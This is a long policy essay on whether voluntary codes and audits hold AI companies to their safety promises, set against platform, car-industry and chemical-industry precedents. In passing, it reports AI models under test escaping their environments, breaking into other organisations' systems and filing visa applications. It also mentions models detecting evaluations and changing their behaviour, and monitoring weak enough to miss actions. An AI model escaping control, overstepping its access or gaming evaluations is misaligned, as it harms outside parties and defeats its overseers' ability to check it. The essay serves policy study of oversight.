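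Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, security included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. That question had become urgent over the summer.

### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews revealed the inquiry on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Huxiu links the incidents to the August round, but later reports say the AI Office sent the two companies its requests in October.

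Both companies had signed the code, and the AI Office had spent a year in cooperative dialogue with providers, but the voluntary documents still did not satisfy the office. This suggests that the dialogues could not replace the power to demand answers. It doesn't prove that the dialogues failed, because two serious incidents are an unusually hard test of voluntary disclosure.

The inquiry depends on whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. Huxiu's analysis shows how three of the Act's definitions together exclude them. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU. If a company has not yet done that, it is hard to see which of the duties in Articles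 53 and 55 it could have broken.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put a model into service because the model escaped, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, said that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. One of the organisations affected, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

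The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the AI Act already contains one, because the definitions depend on whether a company supplies a model, not on whether the model causes harm. On the wording alone, Scannell's argument on this point is stronger.

The Commission may have a stronger case if it focuses on how the companies assessed risk. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some of the Act's duties begin before release. For example, a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. If the company later releases the model, the AI Office can ask whether the company's risk assessment took proper account of what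 happened in testing.

This argument covers a model that a company plans to sell, but it is much weaker for one intended only for internal use, even though such a model could escape in the same way. The release dates also matter because the research exemption no longer applies once a model is on the market, and Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, Sol.

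Signing the code does not settle whether the Act covers testing, because the code does not extend the law. If the Act excludes testing, a signatory that promised to manage risks throughout a model's life could not be fined for breaking that promise during testing. The Seoul commitments were broader, covering decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it, but nobody could enforce them.

The gap would also limit which incidents the AI Office learns about. Members of the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. If the duty to report serious incidents begins only when a model reaches the market, companies do not have to disclose earlier ones unless another law or their own policies require it.

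On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. Any proceedings may first lead to a ruling on the Act's scope rather than on the quality of the companies' safety work.

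### The separate code on labelling AI-generated content

The EU has a second AI code, on marking and labelling content that AI has generated or altered. It helps companies meet Article 50 of the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by that date. According to the European Commission, non-signatories must show national authorities that they comply in another way. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission set common rules if it finds this code inadequate, as it can for general-purpose models.

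The labelling code is much easier for outsiders to check than the safety chapter. Anyone can generate an image with a company's product and look for the mark, and researchers can repeat the test at random times without warning. This test would not show whether marks survive editing or whether viewers notice the labels, but researchers could measure both without asking any company for access.

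## From pledges to audits in the United States, 2025 and 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so checks on American AI companies have come from the White House and the states. The White House has persuaded six companies to accept outside auditors under a voluntary arrangement that carries no fines. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that turn some of the earlier promises into duties, with fines for violations.

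### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). All of the companies except xAI had joined the White House commitments of 2023, as had Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord.

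The accord followed the testing accidents that the EU's AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about. Anthropic had by then reported four such cases, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The whole document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It asks each company for four layers of checks:

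1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and the auditors and sees that the company fixes any problems.

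The accord set no dates. Setting them was left to a new AI task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Another Anthropic incident prompted the task force's first action. A model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

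On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) took them from the White House's statement. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and xAI, and the statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
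| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | January 2027 |

Companies must hire an auditor up to a month before they need any standards for the auditor to apply. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, but auditors don't have to finish any work by then, so the first board reviews will probably rely on the companies' own staff.

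### What the accord leaves to the companies

Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it, although neither the accord nor the December statement mentions payment. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms also hire and pay their auditors, but the law bars any auditor whose fee depends on the result or who has recently sold the platform related services. The accord calls only for an "independent" auditor and does not define the word.

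The accord also gives auditors no specific rights of access. Each company and its auditor will have to negotiate access, whereas the European Commission can demand it. Access largely determines what an audit can establish. An auditor who reads a company's policies can confirm that a control exists on paper, but needs to examine logs, run the model and question staff to find out whether it works.

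The auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase from the accord quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a monitoring system to check one in a hundred of the actions its models take during testing. If the system checks that many, it is operating as intended, even if a model could easily break into another organisation's network through the unchecked actions. An auditor might object to such a weak design, but the accord doesn't require an opinion on it. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria to apply.

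The auditors report to the board committee. Neither the four layers nor the December dates require a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not what it found. The signatories wrote that the checks would give the public confidence in the technology, but the roadmap for technical controls is the only item on the December list that they must announce.

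A company that misses a deadline or fails its audit faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The FTC can still act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would be taking a legal risk. The administration has also shown that it can act against a model without a new statute. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Nobody in the administration has publicly tied either power to the accord's deadlines, so companies don't know what would happen if they missed one.

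### What the three state laws add

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Each law takes a promise companies had already made and makes it more definite.

| Earlier voluntary promise | What state law adds |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | A duty to publish one and follow it, in California and New York |
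| Share information about risks (White House, 2023) | A deadline for reporting serious incidents: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Have outsiders test models (White House, 2023) | Yearly independent audits in Illinois, starting in 2028 |
| No penalty in either set of promises | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and for a first violation in New York |

The California and New York laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, the developer must also have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. In California, then, these duties don't apply to a company that trains an equally capable model below that threshold, or to a company with less revenue, however capable its model is.

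California's law requires a company's framework to describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The last requirement covers models that have not gone on sale, which the AI Act may not cover. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

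The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadlines, though the deadlines look strict. Under California's law as passed in 2025, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped from a test and broke into a company's servers without hurting anyone might not meet either condition. The accidents that led to the White House accord could therefore have fallen outside the state's reporting duty.

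Illinois goes furthest on outside checks. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identified SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits begin about a year after the White House signatories are due to hire their auditors, so if the accord works as planned, the companies will already have some experience of being audited when Illinois requires it.

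### How a company's own words become enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering topics that the state sets. The company decides what to promise on each topic. If the company breaks a promise, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

A company's framework might promise that outside experts will test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the company then releases a model without that test, it has violated its framework and can be fined. If the framework had promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", the same release would probably be lawful. The vaguer wording removes most of the legal risk and has no downside for the company.

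The incentive to write weaker frameworks is therefore real, but the size of the fines limits it. The expected fine for making a firm promise is roughly

*b* × *d* × *F*,

where *b* is the chance that the company breaks the promise, *d* the chance that the state detects and proves it, and *F* the fine. With a 20% chance of a breach, a 50% chance of proof and a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000. The smallest company these laws cover earns 5,000 times as much in a year. Legal fees and bad publicity would add to the cost, and repeated violations could multiply it, but the fine alone is a poor reason to rewrite a safety policy. It is an equally poor reason to keep a promise that would delay an important model.

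Larger fines would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to make fewer of them. Yearly audits would have the same effect because they raise the chance of detecting a breach. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it cut its commitments under the EU disinformation code, and an AI company facing an Illinois audit could cut its commitments for the same reason.

SB 53 partly protects against this. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so critics can compare the new version with the old one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can still openly choose a low standard under both rules.

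Companies can also divide their promises between documents, as Anthropic does with its legally required framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This lets a company publish ambitious goals without risking a fine for each one it misses. It also means that a state may not be able to enforce the promises that sound firmest.

A better remedy is a minimum standard that does not depend on the company's wording. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this standard and brought the law closer to California's. "Unreasonable risk" would have been hard to apply to a new technology, but a company could not have avoided the standard by writing a vaguer framework.

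### The argument over the voluntary route

Trump described the accord as "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection" (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it.

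Speed is the best argument for their approach. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and will not require an audit until 2028. An accord is also easier to revise than a law when a standard turns out to be badly designed, and it applies to a company's operations everywhere, not just in one state.

Critics object mainly to secrecy and weak enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Three weeks before the signing, a coalition wrote to Trump about a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which the administration had completed in August but not published. In the letter, released by the AI policy advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition asked for the text to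 be made public and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier systems. The accord's text is public, so the complaint does not apply to it directly, but the public will be similarly uninformed if the auditors' findings stay inside the companies.

The companies' political ties add to the distrust. The Straits Times also reported that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes it harder for the administration to present itself as a disinterested judge of OpenAI's compliance, though it does not prove that the money influenced the accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

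The critics have the stronger case on accountability, and the administration on timing. The two approaches are compatible, since a company can hire an auditor under the accord this year and give the same auditor's work to Illinois later. They conflict only if the federal government uses its voluntary scheme to justify removing the state laws.

The federal government has already tried to weaken state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and attach conditions to some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states continued to enact them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July 2026. By November, New York had opened registration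 for the developers its law will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

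## What the cases share and what they predict for frontier AI

The platform codes and the AI commitments cover different subjects, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

| Case | What was measured | Who measured it | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech code, 2016–2022 | Share of notices reviewed within 24 hours, share of content removed | Civil society organisations, for the Commission | Review rate rose from 40% to 90.4%, then fell to 64.4% | The DSA and a revised code |
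| Revised hate speech code, 2025 | The same rates, without disputed or mistaken notices | Organisations the platforms had approved, and paid auditors | 57.7% reviewed in time, 60.6% removed | Auditors criticised some platforms, but no fine followed |
| Disinformation code, 2018–2025 | Mostly the companies' own activity | The companies, with outside checks by EDMO and others | Fuller reports, no proof that disinformation fell | Companies dropped 31% of their measures before the code came under the DSA |
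| White House commitments, 2023 | Published evidence on 30 indicators | Wang and colleagues, unofficially | Average score of 53% | No consequence for low scorers |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Whether a framework existed, then its quality | METR, Stelling and colleagues and others, unofficially | Ten of 16 original signatories published one, but ratings were low | California and the EU made frameworks part of their rules |
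| EU general-purpose AI code, 2025 | Frameworks and model reports | The AI Office, mostly in private | No published results for each company | Formal requests for information from August 2026 |
| White House accord, 2026 | Whether internal controls work as intended | Auditors the companies hire | None yet | No penalty in the accord |

### Recurring patterns and their exceptions

Companies tend to improve quickly on whatever outsiders can see. The 24-hour review rate for hate speech more than doubled in three years, platforms opened public libraries of political adverts before the 2019 European elections, and the number of AI companies with safety frameworks rose from three to twelve around the Seoul deadline. Nobody can say whether signing the White House commitments improved anything, because nobody recorded what the companies did beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories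 publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

The gains often fade, but promises to write things down have held up better than promises to do something expensive. Platforms reviewed hate speech more slowly after 2019, and several AI companies weakened their promises to pause development. Over similar periods, the platforms' reports on disinformation became more detailed and the AI frameworks became fuller.

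Some platforms also did better when they knew they were being tested. Michalon compares this with the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when someone is watching. The evidence was strong for YouTube's removals and Twitter's replies but mostly absent for Facebook's removals, so the effect depends on the company and the measure. With AI, the product itself may also behave differently during a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research showing that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A company could therefore cooperate fully with a test and still produce a misleading result.

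Signatories usually help shape how they are assessed. Platforms have the final say on who monitors them under the revised hate speech code, and AI companies set their own danger thresholds. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the United States, large AI companies had read the federal government's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models by September 2026, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The EU's AI code is the main exception, since independent experts drafted it and the Commission chooses any outside evaluators.

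The last pattern, in which companies withdraw promises that are about to gain legal weight, does not hold equally across the codes. Companies withdrew the most promises from the disinformation code, where they could choose individual measures. The hate speech code still had 12 signatories after it came under the same law as the disinformation code, and most leading American developers signed the EU's AI code, where they had to accept or reject whole chapters.

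Some of the cuts also removed duplication. In the form listing its commitments, TikTok (2025) declined a measure on safe design because the DSA already required the same work and a yearly audit of it. That is a reasonable explanation for declining one measure, but it doesn't explain the cuts to the many measures that had no equivalent in the law.

### Promises that depend on rivals

TikTok made keeping its fact-checking measures conditional on similar platforms doing the same, and several AI companies have comparable conditions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks considered risk relative to their competitors, explicitly or implicitly. The table compares TikTok's condition with the wording in force at three of those companies in October 2025.

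| Company | What could lead it to do less | What it promised in that case |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Similar platforms do not accept fact-checking measures | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | To confirm this rigorously, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
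| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding, and also requires the company to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If several careful companies adopted the same clause, they could not push one another's safeguards down, because each would have to stay more protective than the rival it cited. But one reckless company outside the group would let all of them loosen their safeguards to just above its level.

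An AI company that wants to use its clause has to establish that a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would leave total risk about the same. All three are hard to know. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, and it would presumably find a competitor's model harder to assess.

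The claim about total risk is also weaker than it sounds. For misuse, it holds only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining it with another. Accidents such as harmful medical advice become more common as more people use models with weak safeguards. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one with the same independent risk nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. Williams and colleagues conclude that the industry should not treat these clauses as best practice without much more analysis.

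Anthropic cited a collective action problem when it dropped its pause commitment. That problem is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer, but a weak one for letting each company judge its competitors in private.

### The carmakers' promise of 1998

The digital cases are recent and similar, so an older case from the car industry is a useful check on the patterns. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the Commission that new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than the 1995 level of 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

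The promise was exact and the Commission reported on it every year, so it avoided two weaknesses of the disinformation code. But each association committed to the target collectively, as DieselNet's *EU* explains, so a carmaker that made no progress had broken no promise of its own and could leave the effort to the others.

Emissions fell by 11.8% between 1995 and 2003, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), but steady progress towards the target would have required about 15%. Around that time, an anonymous Commission source predicted that European carmakers would narrowly miss the target. The source told Just Auto's *Belgium* that colleagues knew this too, but that it was "politically incorrect to say it". The source expected 145 to 148 grams in 2008, but actual emissions were higher.

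The figures below, in grams per kilometre, come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010).

| Association | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA (target: 140 by 2008) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| JAMA (target: 140 by 2009) | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| KAMA (target: 140 by 2009) | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

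ACEA missed its target by 12.3 grams, while the Japanese and Korean carmakers came close to theirs. In February 2007 the Commission announced it would propose binding limits. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, says the recognition that carmakers would miss the target inspired the law.

ACEA's average fell by about 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, and by about 4.9 grams a year over the next three years. The approaching law was one cause, but oil prices also reached a record in 2008, several countries started taxing cars by their emissions, and the recession changed what people bought. By contrast, average performance under the hate speech code got worse while the DSA was on its way.

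A likely reason for the difference is that the car law used the same measure as the voluntary promise, so a carmaker that cut emissions early was already closer to complying. The DSA contains no 24-hour target for reviewing hate speech, so a platform with an excellent review rate in 2022 had much less of a head start.

The EU originally aimed for an average of 120 grams for new cars by 2012. The 2009 regulation set the limit at 130 grams, and it took full effect only in 2015. In its first year the limit applied to only 65% of new cars, and the Commission estimated that the industry had, on average, already met that requirement in 2009. Binding rules solved the problem of collective responsibility, but they took full effect later and were weaker than the EU had first planned.

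The Commission handled this change in measurement better than the one for hate speech. It stopped correcting the figures for an old change in the test, because the new law did not require the correction, and the European Commission (2009) declared that it no longer needed to monitor the voluntary promise. But in its final evaluation it published the figures both with and without the correction, so readers could follow the trend. It could also have published the 2025 hate speech results under both the old and new counting rules.

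All these figures come from a standard laboratory test, and cars generally emit more on the road. Suppose, for illustration, that road emissions were 10% above the test figure in 2000 and 20% above it in 2009. ACEA's official improvement of 14% would then have been only about 6% on the road. In this way, a company can improve a score much faster than it improves what the score is meant to represent.

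### Responsible Care and the missing comparison group

None of the platform or AI studies can fully show what companies would have done without a code. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* came closer by comparing chemical companies that had joined a voluntary programme with companies that had not.

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after public confidence in the industry had collapsed following accidents such as the Bhopal disaster in India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for not meeting the requirements.

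King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and product type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not visibly reduce emissions, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

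Total toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period. The decline sped up after 1990, mainly because non-members were improving faster. Anyone studying only the members would probably have seen emissions fall and might have credited the code. The same caution applies to crediting the hate speech code for its early gains, or the Seoul commitments for the frameworks that appeared around their deadline.

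King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies look alike once they have all joined. AI commitments carry the same risk. The Frontier Model Forum can truthfully report that all its members have frameworks, whether or not those frameworks are good. Independent ratings help because they show how widely the frameworks differ.

The kind of company that joins seems to differ, however. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum were the six highest scorers in the study of the White House commitments. That study measured documentation, so it doesn't prove that they were the safest companies, but nothing in it suggests that the weakest performers had joined to hide their poor performance.

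Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After reviewing earlier research, King and Lenox attribute the success of the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly to the federal regulator behind it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and limited competition. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes need outside pressure and impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

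By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). So a weak code can improve, though this one took more than a decade to add outside checks.

### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

Outsiders can test a platform's moderation by reporting a post and checking whether it is removed, but they can't watch a company train a model. The AI Office can demand weights and source code, which reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. Rost argues that disclosure works well for a simple tool, such as a formula that predicts reoffending, because an expert who sees the formula can evaluate it. An expert with full access to a frontier model may still not know how it will behave. Rost's argument is plausible,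 but the ratings offered for it are weak evidence, because Rost was the only person who rated the six oversight systems and acknowledges that the weakest results might reflect poor institutions rather than more capable AI.

Numbers are the next difficulty. In 2022 the organisations monitoring hate speech sent 3,634 notices, and platforms removed 63.6% of the content. If the notices had been a random sample, the 95% margin of error would have been

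1.96 × √(0.636 × 0.364 / 3,634) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 percentage points. The sample was not random, so the true uncertainty was larger, but the monitors had enough cases to detect a substantial change from one year to the next.

Suppose a company releases 20 frontier models without a serious incident. If every release carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *r*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 14%. By the usual statistical standard, 20 incident-free releases are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 14% per release. A company would need about 300 incident-free releases to rule out a risk of 1%.

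Showing that a code made a difference is even harder. If a code cut the risk of an incident from 10% to 5% per release, researchers would need roughly 430 releases before the code and 430 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Models also change so quickly that the earliest releases would be weak evidence about the latest.

King and Lenox faced the same problem with chemical accidents, which were too rare to judge individual companies by, so they measured routine emissions instead. AI regulators could count warning signs that occur more often, such as models breaking out of a test environment or safety reports arriving after a release. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 suggest that such events are frequent enough to count. But the counts will be comparable only if every company has to report the same kinds of events.

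AI companies' promises are also less clear than the platforms'. A platform and its critics understand "within 24 hours" the same way, but "acceptable risk" has no such shared meaning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that Anthropic has said it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance.

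Risk thresholds can be worded more clearly. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample document for companies following the EU code, defines one unacceptable risk as a model that can independently carry out cyberattacks of the kind associated with nation states, at no more than the cost of human experts. Evaluators could at least try to test for that. But the EU code does not prescribe the wording, so a company can choose a higher or vaguer threshold.

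Finally, the EU's AI code was backed by a law from the start. The hate speech results of 2016 to 2022 come from companies that were trying to avoid or delay legislation, which is no longer possible for an AI company in the EU. Platforms' behavior once they expected audits and fines is a better guide to the EU code. The early platform record fits the American commitments more closely, since Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier models.

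### The best case for AI codes

AI codes have advantages that the platform codes lacked. The EU can demand evidence and fine a company that withholds it. The frontier industry is also small, with six companies in the White House accord, so one company's failure is easier to notice. In size, the industry looks more like nuclear power than like the 1,500 companies in the chemical study, although AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did.

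AI companies also have more to gain from some of their promises than platforms did. A developer that protects its model weights, for example, is guarding its most valuable property. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after one of its models neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI adopted monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead. That is a large expense for a safety measure, but the security breach that preceded it may have prompted it more than any code did.

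Courts may impose some of the missing penalties. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States, because judges in negligence cases ask what a reasonable company would do, not just what most companies do. A published framework could help a victim show that a company knew about a danger and how to reduce it. Williams and colleagues add that a company might face greater liability if it recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards because a rival had done so. But the threat of liability also gives lawyers a reason to advise companies against making clear promises.

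Supporters of self-regulation also value its flexibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards an industry standard, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. The history of Responsible Care partly supports this hope, but only in the period after the chemical industry accepted outside verification.

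The best argument is persuasive for the EU code if the AI Office uses its powers, but it is much weaker for commitments that let companies set the standard and choose the auditor.

### Six conditional predictions

The platform, car and chemical records are too different to support precise forecasts. They do support predictions that later evidence could prove wrong.

1. **If a promise has a date and the public can see the result, most leading companies will keep it.** The six signatories of the White House accord are due to announce roadmaps for their technical controls by the end of December 2026. Five or six roadmaps on time would support the prediction, and three or fewer would count heavily against it. The Seoul record is moderately favourable, because most but not all of the original signatories published a framework.

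2. **If a coming law will test the same thing as a code, companies will improve before the law applies.** They will do less about promises the law ignores. Carmakers sped up before the 2009 regulation, and AI companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached while weakening their promises to pause. The Illinois audits of 2028 offer another test. The prediction would fail if companies neglected the controls that auditors will examine, or if they made firm new promises that no law required.

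3. **If companies write the promises that auditors will enforce, their wording will become weaker unless the law sets a minimum.** Researchers can test this by counting firm commitments in successive frameworks, because California requires companies to publish material changes. The evidence so far is mixed, since Meta refused the EU code but most of its American rivals signed. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework is a useful case because it came when a model was close to triggering the strictest requirements. If the new version keeps those requirements or tightens them, that will count against the prediction.

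4. **If a major developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, companies with clauses about rivals will loosen theirs.** OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, so outsiders should be able to see it. A company that kept stricter safeguards for months while losing customers would be strong evidence against the prediction. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before any rival had forced the issue, which supports it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This shows that a company can still slow down alone, although Anthropic chose the length of the delay and nobody could have enforced it.

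5. **If companies know what evaluators will test and when, some will do better than they would in a surprise test.** The AI Office could check by running similar tests twice, once with the company's logging on and once with it off. A consistent gap at one or more companies would support the prediction, while matching results across the industry would refute it. The AI commitments have not yet produced a comparison of this kind. On the platform evidence, the gap will probably be large at a few companies and negligible at others.

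6. **If outsiders judge companies mainly by their documents, ratings will rise without a matching fall in serious incidents.** Anthropic and OpenAI received the two highest grades for safety frameworks in July 2026, yet both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. This is only weak support, because careful companies may detect and disclose more of their failures. A fair test needs every developer to report the same kinds of incident, along with how much testing it did. If the companies with the best-rated frameworks then had clearly fewer incidents for the same amount of testing, the documents would deserve more trust than the platform record suggests.
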